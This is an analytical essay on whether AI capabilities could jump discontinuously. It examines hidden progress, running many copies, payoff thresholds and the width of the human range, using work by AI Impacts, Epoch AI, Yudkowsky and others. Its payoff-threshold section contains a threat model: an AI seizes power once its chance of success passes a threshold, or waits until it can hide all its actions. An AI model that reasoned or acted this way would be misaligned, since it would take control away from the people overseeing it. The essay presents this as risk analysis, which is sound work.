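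The first human-level AI could seem far above earlier systems to outsiders if progress sped up in private. Suppose a company released nothing for two years while AI systems helped it advance six times as fast as before. It would then reveal the equivalent of twelve years of progress at the old rate, ten more than outsiders had expected. Each model might have been only slightly better than the last, so nobody inside the company would have seen a jump. Rival companies and governments would still face a sudden change in what the company could do.

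Even without secrecy, outsiders can be surprised if they follow the wrong trend. With the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone watching rockets could have predicted this, because rocket speeds were rising more quickly than plane speeds and an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Someone who watched only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no such warning.

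Secrecy and a real jump can also occur together. The Manhattan Project hid its work from nearly everyone, so the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 came as a shock. But even the project's own scientists had seen a jump in explosive power when they tested the first bomb three weeks earlier. To tell hidden progress from a real jump in AI, outsiders would need dated test results for a company's unreleased models. Steadily rising scores would mean that the company had only hidden its progress, whereas a sudden rise between consecutive internal models would be evidence that AI can start far above earlier systems.

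## Running many copies at once

A company that built one human-level AI could soon have many. Copying software costs almost nothing, so with enough chips, millions of copies could be at work within days. AI Impacts calls this argument "deployment scaling". The suggested jump is in the world's total intelligence, or at least in the part outside human brains.

AI Impacts replies that almost every product, and software especially, takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce. If easy copying caused jumps, we would see them everywhere. We don't, because many copies of something slightly worse usually already exist. A new audio player might spread to millions of computers, but on each one it only replaces a player that was nearly as good. The group concludes that the argument seems to "rest on a confusion" and fails unless some other large discontinuity already exists.

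It conceded that human-level AI would have spread quickly if somebody had built it when the catalogue appeared, because running it would have been a much better use of the hardware than what people were already doing with it. But such an AI would already have been a jump by other measures, and copying would only have amplified that jump.

Suppose the world has 10 million human researchers and 50 million copies of an AI that each do 1% of a researcher's work, for a total equivalent to 10.5 million researchers. If the next model does 2%, the total rises to 11 million. If it does 100%, the total rises to 60 million. With only 5,000 copies, going from 1% to 100% would raise the total by about 0.05%. So the number of copies affects how much a better model changes the world, but not how much better it is than the previous model.

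### What the training hardware could run

The "train versus test" argument adds a reason to expect that whoever develops AGI will already own enough chips to run vast numbers of copies. Finding a design for AGI should take much more computing power than training one system, which in turn takes much more than running it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. *Counting AGIs* quotes a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it.

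Published estimates allow a rough check of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4. If training took 100 days, the chips did 2.1 × 10²³ operations a day. More recently, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the 44% running models did about 10²⁵ operations a day. If the other 56%, which OpenAI used for training and experiments, could run models equally well, they would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ a day.

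Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The calculation below uses 300 billion and assumes that GPT-4's training chips would do as many operations a day running a model as they did in training.

One way to convert tokens into human work is to assume that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Another is to count the tokens a model uses to do the same work. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

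| | Chips for one GPT-4-sized training run | OpenAI's training and research chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per day | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Tokens per day | 700 billion | 43 trillion |
| Equivalent workers, from thinking speed | 2.9 million | 180 million |
| Equivalent workers, from software tasks | 90,000 to 900,000 | 5 million to 54 million |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the GPT-4-sized run had taken nine months, which Epoch AI considers about the longest worthwhile, it would have needed fewer chips, and the numbers in the first column would fall by almost two thirds. The numbers are also for copies of GPT-5, which can't do everything a person can, and a human-level AI might need more computing power to run. Even in November 2026, when Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee.

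Training hardware can indeed run a great many copies. But OpenAI was already using 44% of its chips to run models, so switching the rest to that work would have multiplied the number of copies by only 2.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the switch would have equaled about eleven months of growth.

A company could also run more copies on one job by moving chips from other work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies that do AI research, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Using the other 94% as well would multiply the number of copies by about 17, which is equal to three years of growth at the same rate, but would leave no chips for experiments. Moving chips would make the most difference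 at a company that had been using nearly all of them for training and running hardly any models.

AI Impacts considers the train versus test argument a variant of the deployment scaling argument and "similarly weak", but finds it more plausible in this case that it has missed a stronger form of the argument.

Epoch AI's account of increasing returns might be an argument for a jump. Using more computing power to train a model can reduce the amount needed to run it at the same standard. In Epoch AI's simple model, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computing power used for running AI, *T* is the computing power used for training it, and *c* is around 1. Doubling both roughly quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. If AI systems could make more chips, growth would keep accelerating. But the trade-off between training and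 running works only over a limited range, usually a few orders of magnitude, and growth in Epoch AI's model accelerates without any single large step.

### Who trains the weaker system

Christiano applies his argument about investors here too. He argues that somebody would already have paid to train a slightly worse AI, and that its copies would already be in wide use.

Yudkowsky answered that before evolution could produce a human, it could produce a *Homo erectus*, which is a slightly worse human. He thought Christiano's reasoning about investors made sense only if one had already ruled out thresholds in the technology, in its capabilities and in its effects on the world. Christiano's reasoning also assumes that developers can control the strongest AI they can build. If they can't, they might not dare to run a million copies of the slightly worse one, and it would never earn the expected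 profits.

Companies have been running weaker models on a huge scale, as Christiano would expect. If the first human-level AI had arrived in 2018, most suitable chips would have been doing something unrelated, but that is less likely now. This change doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, because a model that crossed a threshold would still be much better than the copies it replaced.

### Two smooth curves and a sharp bend

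MacAskill and Moorhouse make a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on copies appearing suddenly. They estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They get the 25 by multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in how efficiently AI systems run by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available to run them. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution.

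If human and AI effort simply add up, growth in the total is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by their shares. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, so the total grows over the following year as follows:

- when AI supplies 0.1% of the effort: 0.001 × 2,400% + 0.999 × 4% = 6.4%
- when AI supplies half of it: 0.5 × 2,400% + 0.5 × 4% = 1,202%

At these rates, AI's share of output takes a little over two years to rise from 0.1% to half. In that time, growth in total output goes from barely noticeable to 13-fold a year, even though the separate growth rates of AI's output and people's output don't change. Christiano described much the same effect to Yudkowsky in 2021, saying the rate of change shifts fairly quickly around the point where AI's output overtakes people's.

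Whether this is a jump depends partly on how often one measures. At 4% a year, 13-fold growth takes about 65 years, so someone with one data point a year who expected the old trend to continue would see a jump of 64 years. With weekly data, the total would grow by about 3% in the first week after AI reached half, which is less than a year of progress at the old rate, and growth would be only slightly faster each week. AI Impacts' definition requires a particular advance to push the measure above its trend, and no particular advance does so here. I would instead call this a sharp change in the rate of progress, which Grace counted separately in her historical work. Someone who tracked AI's effort by itself would have expected this change.

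MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, but they are comparing percentage growth rates (2,400% against 4%). Counted in doublings, AI effort is growing about 80 times as fast. Estimates of the efficiency gain also differ. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, whereas Tadepalli estimated that efficiency grew only 2.5-fold. Even with the lower figure, total effort would grow by about 265% a year once AI supplied half of it, so the bend in total effort doesn't depend on the exact rate.

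A more serious weakness is the assumption that AI's research effort has been rising smoothly. The 25-fold growth is in the number of AI systems of a fixed ability that could run, and a large number of systems that can't do research may contribute almost nothing to it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of leading models at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at roughly ten million. So once AI could do a researcher's whole job, existing hardware might let it supply most of the world's research effort. The total would still bend as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe if the previous model had been nearly as useful, but if that model had been nearly useless, the difference between the two models would cause a jump.

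### How much the extra researchers could do

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a 100-fold increase in researchers speeds up research only about 30-fold, because people duplicate each other's work. A tenfold speed-up would then need about 21.5 times as much effort. Effort would also have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed, since new ideas get harder to find. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would therefore require about 620 times the original effort by the end (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰).

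Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. They imagine that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but that AI effort still grows fivefold a year after matching human effort. After ten years, AI effort would be about ten million times as large, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the present rate.

This result depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher case, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that their conclusion is no longer clear.

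Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains how AI copies working in parallel could duplicate each other's research. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same products, but if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of their paper is mostly worthless. Copies of a single model might be especially prone to duplicating work because they start with the same knowledge and habits. They would need better ways to divide up problems and combine the results, and if these improved more slowly than the number of copies grew, progress would speed up less.

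The need for experiments and equipment also limits progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance without many experiments, and that researchers with abundant AI labour could design much better ones. That seems reasonable on average across all fields, but drug trials would still take time.

### How fast AI spreads

AI Impacts' audio-player reply assumes that the slightly worse system is already in wide use. If it isn't, a new AI could take on a lot of work that no AI had been doing. So whether the reply holds depends on deployment lag, the delay between building a system and putting it to use.

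Christiano expects this delay to shrink gradually as AI improves, while Yudkowsky expects habit and regulation to keep the delay long until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission.

Figures from 2026 suggest that people use AI for much less than it can do. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of occupations that AI could automate. People in the most exposed jobs, such as bookkeepers, used AI for three times as many relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, but still for only a fraction of the tasks it could in theory do. In August, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, in which one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns of a "conversion gap" between those who can turn advanced AI into useful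 work and those who can't.

Replacing one model with another is much quicker than finding new uses for AI. When OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT, users don't have to install anything. They were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. AI Impacts noted that people adopt a new audio player gradually because they already have one. Owning an older version matters less when the provider can switch everybody at once. Each switch still improves the service only by the difference between the old model and the new one.

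The unused ability makes a jump in useful AI work more plausible than the audio-player example suggests. Suppose firms use AI for a tenth of the tasks it could do because it is hard to fit into their work. A slightly more capable model that could learn a firm's procedures as a new employee does might remove most of that difficulty. Use could then rise tenfold without a comparable rise in ability.

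Chips would limit how fast this could happen. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so taking over the rest would have given them only three to five times as much. They could get more useful work from the same chips by dropping less valuable uses, and falling costs would make up the remaining difference within a year or so if recent trends continued.

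Nobody knows yet whether more capable AI will be this much easier to adopt. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests looking at how well training on games, simulations and a company's internal work transfers to messier tasks, such as booking flights. If it transfers well, firms may not need years to adapt each system to their own work. AI Impacts thought copying could only amplify a jump that had already happened. It would be proved wrong if the use of AI for new kinds of work rose several-fold within weeks of a model's release, without a matching leap in the model's test scores.

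## Payoff thresholds

The value of a technology need not rise in proportion to its performance, so AI could suddenly do much more useful work without a jump in its test scores. AI Impacts calls this argument "payoff thresholds". Even if engineers make steady technical progress, something that depends on it, such as economic value or the ability to take over the world, may change abruptly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve continuously until people can sail to the next island.

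Suppose an island is 100 miles away and the range of boats grows by 5% a year. A boat with a range of 96 miles can't reach it, but the next year's boat can go almost 101 miles, so trade with the island can begin. Trade would jump that year even though range grew at its usual rate.

### The gun that is worth a hundred times more

AI Impacts replies that there is a theoretical reason to expect smoother progress in the things people care about directly than in technical measures. In a hypothetical example, guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. Makers who know this will build the faster gun as soon as it costs a little less than a hundred times as much, rather than wait for ordinary progress to reach that speed.

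To see what happens to each quantity, let *V*(*s*) be the value to a soldier of a gun that fires at speed *s*, and let *C*(*s*, *t*) be the cost of making it in year *t*. Ignoring the slight benefit of other gains in speed, *V* is 1 below 500 metres a second and 100 from there up. Makers choose the speed with the largest difference between value and cost, so the net value of a gun in year *t* is

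*N*(*t*) = the maximum over *s* of [*V*(*s*) − *C*(*s*, *t*)]

Suppose an ordinary gun always costs 0.9, while the cost of a 500-metre gun starts at 120 and falls by 10% a year:

| Year | Speed of the gun worth making | Gross value | Cost | Value net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 m/s | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 m/s | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 500 m/s | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 500 m/s | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
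| 4 | 500 m/s | 100 | 78.7 | 21.3 |

In year 2, speed rises fivefold and gross value a hundredfold. If gun speeds had been rising by 2% a year, the jump in speed would equal about 80 years of progress. Net value rises by only 2.7, and it would not jump at all if makers checked their costs every day, because the two guns have the same net value when the faster one becomes the better choice. Net value can't jump while costs fall smoothly, however steep the value function is.

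It can still climb quickly afterwards, from 0.1 to 21.3 in three years in this example. The makers' spending therefore produces a sharp upward bend instead of a jump.

AI Impacts calls the payoff threshold argument theoretical and says it doesn't know how well supported the argument is. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously per dollar.

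### When spending doesn't offset the gain

A payoff threshold can make speed jump only if the makers know where it is. If nobody realizes that 500 metres a second matters, guns will reach that speed gradually, at ordinary cost. Net value will then go from 0.1 to about 99 at once, but speed will stay on its trend. The equivalent for boats is an island that nobody knows about.

Makers may also be unsure whether a 500-metre gun would be so valuable. If they think there is a 10% chance that it would be, they will spend at most about 10 on developing it. They gain about 90 if they are right and lose 10 if they are wrong. So spending can offset the gains on average across all guesses, and still leave a large jump in the few cases where a guess is correct.

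Spending also has to be able to buy progress. Suppose the faster gun needs an undiscovered alloy that more money wouldn't help anyone find. Once somebody finds it by chance, the gun might cost only 5, and speed, gross value and net value would all jump together. An undiscovered learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects could have the same effect if money did little to speed up the search.

A maker without rivals may prefer to wait, because the cost of the faster gun falls by 9.7 between years 2 and 3. If it waited until year 4, net value would rise from 0.1 to 21.3 in one step.

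Finally, the builder has to keep most of the gain. If copycats and customers take nine tenths of it, no one will build the gun until its cost falls to about 10, in year 24 instead of year 2. Everyone together then gains about 90 at once.

Even when all these conditions hold, they are better at preventing a jump in profits than a sudden shift in the balance of power. An army with a fixed budget gains nothing from the first fast guns, because each costs as much as 108 ordinary ones. But nearly all the cost of software is in developing the first copy. A company might spend almost as much on developing a powerful AI as it expected to earn from it, so its profits would not jump, but its rivals would still face the AI's full abilities. Spending on this scale is hard to hide, so the rivals might have some warning.

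### Oceans, rivers and a real gun

If AI Impacts is right about guns, features of products should jump more often than overall value. Its historical investigation fits this, with jumps in 13 of 16 product features but only two of six measures of how well a product did its job. But the pattern has other possible explanations. For instance, designers can improve one feature a lot by sacrificing the others.

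The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, is an example of such a sacrifice. Its shells rose about 25 miles, a jump of 227 years in the altitude record. They carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun could only hit targets the size of a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one, and Germany wanted it to frighten Parisians. A change in what people valued produced a jump in a technical measure but very little military value.

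Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which many people credit with transforming the cotton industry, may also have improved technical performance more than economic value. AI Impacts estimates that the gin brought 10 to 25 years of progress in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, though the data are poor. AI Impacts also tentatively doubts that cost-effectiveness jumped by much. American cotton production was growing about as fast before the invention as after it.

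The boat example has some support too. Four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large, robust jumps concerned speed across the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, an aeroplane and a missile. Each technology already worked over shorter distances but couldn't compete with existing ways of crossing until it could cross the whole ocean. A fifth event, the George Washington Bridge, also involved crossing water. Grace notes that it later became the busiest road bridge in the world, so people may have had unusually good reason to pay for such a long span. The bridge resembles the fast gun, since its builders could see what a crossing would be worth.

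Of these cases, the telegraph best supports the view that value will jump. On the attempt before the second successful cable, the crew laid more than a thousand miles of cable before it broke and they lost the end at sea, so it carried no messages between the continents. On the successful attempt, messages apparently started within a day of the ship's arrival.

People had known for years that a cable would be valuable, but investors didn't spend anything close to its full value on it. Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap between the two working cables to a lack of support, and thinks one determined businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought fast communication forward by years. However, AI Impacts measured the speed of short messages and has no figures for the cable's overall value. None of the crossings is a clear case in which economic value jumped while technique stayed on trend.

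The If Anyone Builds It website gives the transformer as a possible example from AI. Researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was only a modest improvement over competing designs, yet AI systems became far more useful in practice. Value may well have risen faster than technical performance in this case. But the website dates the design to 2017 and its maturity to 2022, so the increase in value could have taken five years.

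### Thresholds that nobody is paying to cross

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept the gun example but deny that it applies to the thresholds that matter most. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thinks progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to graph, but needn't look gradual at the time. People can know the trend in a test score without knowing at what score a system will be able to, for example, find serious flaws in most of the world's software.

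*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* connects this to what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", important facts that people could discover but that few know. Yudkowsky's argument that most investors may overlook the decisive path to AGI depends on such a secret existing. In the gun example, one maker would know about the 500-metre threshold while the others were still making ordinary guns.

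This reply is weaker for AGI as a whole than for the particular abilities AGI depends on. Many companies already expect AGI to be enormously valuable and are investing accordingly. But if AI needs several abilities to be good enough at once, as the *If Anyone Builds It* website suggests may have been true of humans, developers could know that AGI would be valuable without knowing which missing ability would make it possible.

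A threshold can also arise because an agent will attempt something only if its chance of success is high enough. Suppose an AI would gain *G* by seizing power and lose *L* if it tried and failed. If its probability of success is *p*, trying is worthwhile only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, the AI needs a chance of more than 90%. An improvement from 89% to 91% would hardly show up on any test, but an AI that would never have tried before would now try, and probably succeed. Yudkowsky's AI that does nothing until it can hide all of its actions is an extreme example.

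Spending does little to smooth out this kind of threshold, because developers pay for useful work and not for an AI's ability to overthrow them. But the threshold is sharp only if the AI judges its chances accurately. An AI that overestimated them would attempt a takeover too early and give everyone a warning. Different AI systems would also have different values of *G* and *L*, so some might make an attempt at much worse odds than others.

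### Why progress on tests looks smooth

Much of the evidence that AI progress is continuous comes from tests that researchers compete on, and the competition may make the results smoother. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, using the example of ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. One important advance was batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a convenient range during training. Greenblatt says that removing it would badly harm current models, even after retuning. But the paper that introduced it reported an error rate of 4.82%, only slightly below the previous record of 4.94%. He thinks the researchers probably stopped trying to lower the error once they had beaten the record.

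The current record on a test is itself a payoff threshold. A result slightly above it is enough for a publication, and a much better result brings only somewhat more reward, so researchers aim to land just past it. Each success then raises the threshold a little for the next team. This produces a smooth curve even if the ideas behind it are few and large. Greenblatt's list of what mattered on ImageNet has only ten entries, one of which is more computing power. He concludes that smooth progress on tests may be a poor guide to a future in which developers spend far more and have different incentives. One exception to the smooth progress on ImageNet was a network called ResNet, which seems to have beaten the record easily and by a lot.

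One commenter on the post agreed that these incentives put more points on the curve but didn't think they prevented jumps or made the last steps before AGI any smoother. Another objected that the incentives before AGI would be much the same as on ImageNet, because a great many people would be working hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology. Someone replied that people might still find a simple and powerful idea late. Another comment was that ImageNet had little room left for improvement once accuracy passed 90%, so large advances were showing up elsewhere, and Greenblatt himself calls ImageNet records "mostly meaningless garbage".

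Scores can also rise without the model improving much. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses test rankings as a game in which competing developers can spend resources to inflate their scores on a particular test. If developers do a lot of this, a smooth trend in scores reflects how they spread their effort and is weaker evidence of how useful their models are.

*Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, a follow-up post, considers reasons for smooth progress other than researchers' incentives. An aeroplane has many parts, and if engineers improve them independently, good and bad years for each part tend to cancel out. With 100 equally important parts, the relative variation in total progress is a tenth of what it would be for one part. AI models have fewer parts worth improving separately, but the chips and software that train them have many. Progress could also be smooth because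 it consists of many small discoveries. All of these would make technical progress steadier, but steady technical progress could still cross a payoff threshold.

### What would make the argument stronger

AI Impacts concludes that the payoff-threshold argument seems weak. It adds that even if value often jumped, the argument would be only mildly stronger, because the argument offers no reason why AGI should be especially prone to such jumps.

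The strategic version's explanation is that an AI agent, unlike a boat or a gun, might decide when it is worth acting. Other explanations rely on competition between AI and humans, or on the extra value of an AI that can replace a whole worker.

AI Impacts' reply would be more convincing if research showed that jumps are rarer in measures that people work harder to improve. Grace listed this as an open question in 2020. The reply would be less convincing if a small improvement in AI multiplied the profits from some kind of work even though several well-funded companies were already spending heavily to pursue that opportunity. Those are the conditions under which an offset would usually be expected.

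## Overtaking humans and the width of the human range

Competition with people could supply the reason the payoff-threshold argument lacks for expecting a threshold near human level. People run the world's companies, governments and armies, so the most important threshold may be human ability. An AI slightly worse than its human competitors might achieve little, while one slightly better could win nearly everything, even if its ability had improved at the usual rate. AI Impacts calls this the "human-competition threshold".

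AI Impacts treats the argument as a variant of payoff thresholds. Human dominance makes one level of intelligence special, so the argument doesn't require anything else in nature to do so. It is also a reason to expect AGI to be more prone to jumps than boats or guns, since new technologies rarely overtake anything as widespread and important as people.

AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, so there is no single human level for an AI to pass. Even passing one particular person is unlikely to change much at once, because a job contains many tasks and the machine will be better at some and worse at others. An exception would be if a rule made an employer choose either the person or the machine for every task. AI Impacts calls the argument weak, but would reconsider if evidence suggested that people differ very little in some mental ability that matters almost everywhere.

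Direct contests can produce a sharper threshold than these replies suggest. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is *d* points above an opponent's scores 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average. A program 50 points below the world champion would score 43%, and one 50 points above would score 57%, so overtaking the champion makes little difference to a single game. But over a match of 100 games, ignoring draws, the program's chance of winning most of them rises from about 6% to about 91%. If wars or markets are like long matches, a modest gain in ability could shift a lot of power. The speed of that shift depends on how quickly AI gains those 100 points.

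### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that the human range is narrow in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, he writes, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He prefers a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and most of the line to the right of Einstein. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ by a few genetic tweaks at most. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

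Bostrom used the diagram to forecast that AI will pass quickly through the human range. "The train doesn't stop at humanville station", he says in a talk excerpted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*. He imagines AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more still to reach the village idiot, then surpassing the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later.

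The diagram shows how much brains differ in design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this tells us very little about how much work it takes to improve an AI, which is what the forecast is about. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A broken one needs only an afternoon of repairs because it already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. But someone building a car from scratch shouldn't expect it to reach rocket speed soon after it reaches two miles an hour. Similarly, the least able people may have the same good design as everyone else, with some faults in it. In an extreme case, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, yet AI passed the level of the dead years ago and did not quickly reach the level of the living.

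Grace adds that we should expect people to vary in intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so some people carry more of them than others.

Some evidence for a wide human range comes from large differences among people who were probably above average to begin with. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts accepts that these differences may come from training or from separate skills, which weakens the case for a wide range, and that human variation alone is little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

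*How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* claims that on many tasks the typical practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best. One commenter replied that people could differ by a factor of ten at most, and thought the real range was much narrower. Another suspected that the gap looks bigger in distinctly human activities, such as programming, than in things other animals also do, such as navigating a maze.

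### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players or trained experts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) has the most detailed ratings. The other studies are *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*; Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020); Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), which covers a strategy video game; and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which covers labelling photographs.

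| Task | Beginner level | Top or expert level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The rating of 800 for the 1957 chess program comes from a diagram with no stated source. The StarCraft program beat a strong professional, not the world's best player, and it may have benefited from giving commands faster than a person can. For ImageNet, the "beginners" were five people connected with the project, and the expert standard was a single trained annotator.

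Even so, the board games are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's train. Chess programs spent almost no time below the level of a human beginner and then half a century within the human range. Their rate of improvement barely changed when they overtook people. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957, when they were rated 800, and 2006, when they reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year.

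Go is a partial exception. Programs took over 30 years to cross the whole human range, but Alexander points out in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that the last stretch was very quick. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by the following March one had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

ImageNet looks more like Yudkowsky's diagram. Programs took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. One likely reason is that "beginner" means something different here. An adult who has never seen the test has still spent decades recognizing objects, whereas a beginner at chess has hardly played. The human range therefore starts much nearer the top. But a short distance near the top can also take a long time. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic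 retinopathy*, describes programs that look for eye damage in photographs. They began just below the level of eye doctors in 1996 and didn't clearly match them until 2016. (Johnson gives the crossing as about ten years, but these dates are twenty years apart.)

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he tried several ways of reconciling the two. One was that our brains may have evolved for other things and play chess only by a clumsy workaround, like a powerful gaming computer whose owner can do sums only by building a calculator out of blocks inside a game. That would make weak players very weak. But it doesn't explain driving, which relies on abilities that did evolve, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

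He eventually considered that the diagram might be wrong and that people might really differ enormously. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee and kept the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein.

### Faster crossings since 2020

Language models have moved through the human range on many written tests much faster than earlier programs did in board games. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best AI score rose 48.9 percentage points in one year to reach 87.7% in December 2024, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) puts the average for experts in the relevant field at about 70%, so AI went from far below the experts to well above them in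 that year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now stay hard for only months.

AI crossed the human range in competition mathematics nearly as quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of competition problems, in 2021. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language models at the time scored below 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022 and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024, so AI took a little over two years to go from beating the student to beating the medallist. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems.

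Progress in research mathematics is harder to compare with the human range. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The best models solved only a few of them at the time, but scores have risen a lot since. Most people would score zero, so this rise doesn't measure progress from beginner to expert. Solving problems posed by others is also only part of a mathematician's work.

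The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made a broader estimate by putting human and AI scores from many technical and scientific tests on one scale. According to an AI-generated news summary, *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (Smith, 2026), the best models passed the average person in late 2022, a skilled generalist in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. The Lab forecast that they would pass top performers in October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028. Going from the average person's level to that of top performers would then take about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

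These comparisons depend on which people took the tests. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* criticizes researchers for often using whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students and collaborators. Testing only such people makes the human range look narrower than it is, so AI seems to cross it sooner.

### Width and speed

If the human range is *W* points wide and AI gains *v* points a year, AI takes *W*/*v* years to cross it. In chess, the range from a beginner's rating of 800 to the highest human rating of 2882 is 2,082 points. The table compares crossing times for this range and an imaginary one a tenth as wide, at roughly the historical pace of AI progress and at ten times that pace.

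| Width of the human range | AI gains 43 points a year | AI gains 430 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,082 points | 48 years | 4.8 years |
| 208 points | 4.8 years | 6 months |

AI can take as long to cross a narrow range slowly as to cross a wide range quickly. So the time AI takes to cross the human range doesn't prove how wide the range is, whether that time is long, as in board games, or short, as in the crossings since 2020. Comparing it with the time machines spent below beginner level is a better guide to relative width, provided the pace of progress was about the same in both periods. By that standard, the human range is wide in chess and fairly narrow in object recognition.

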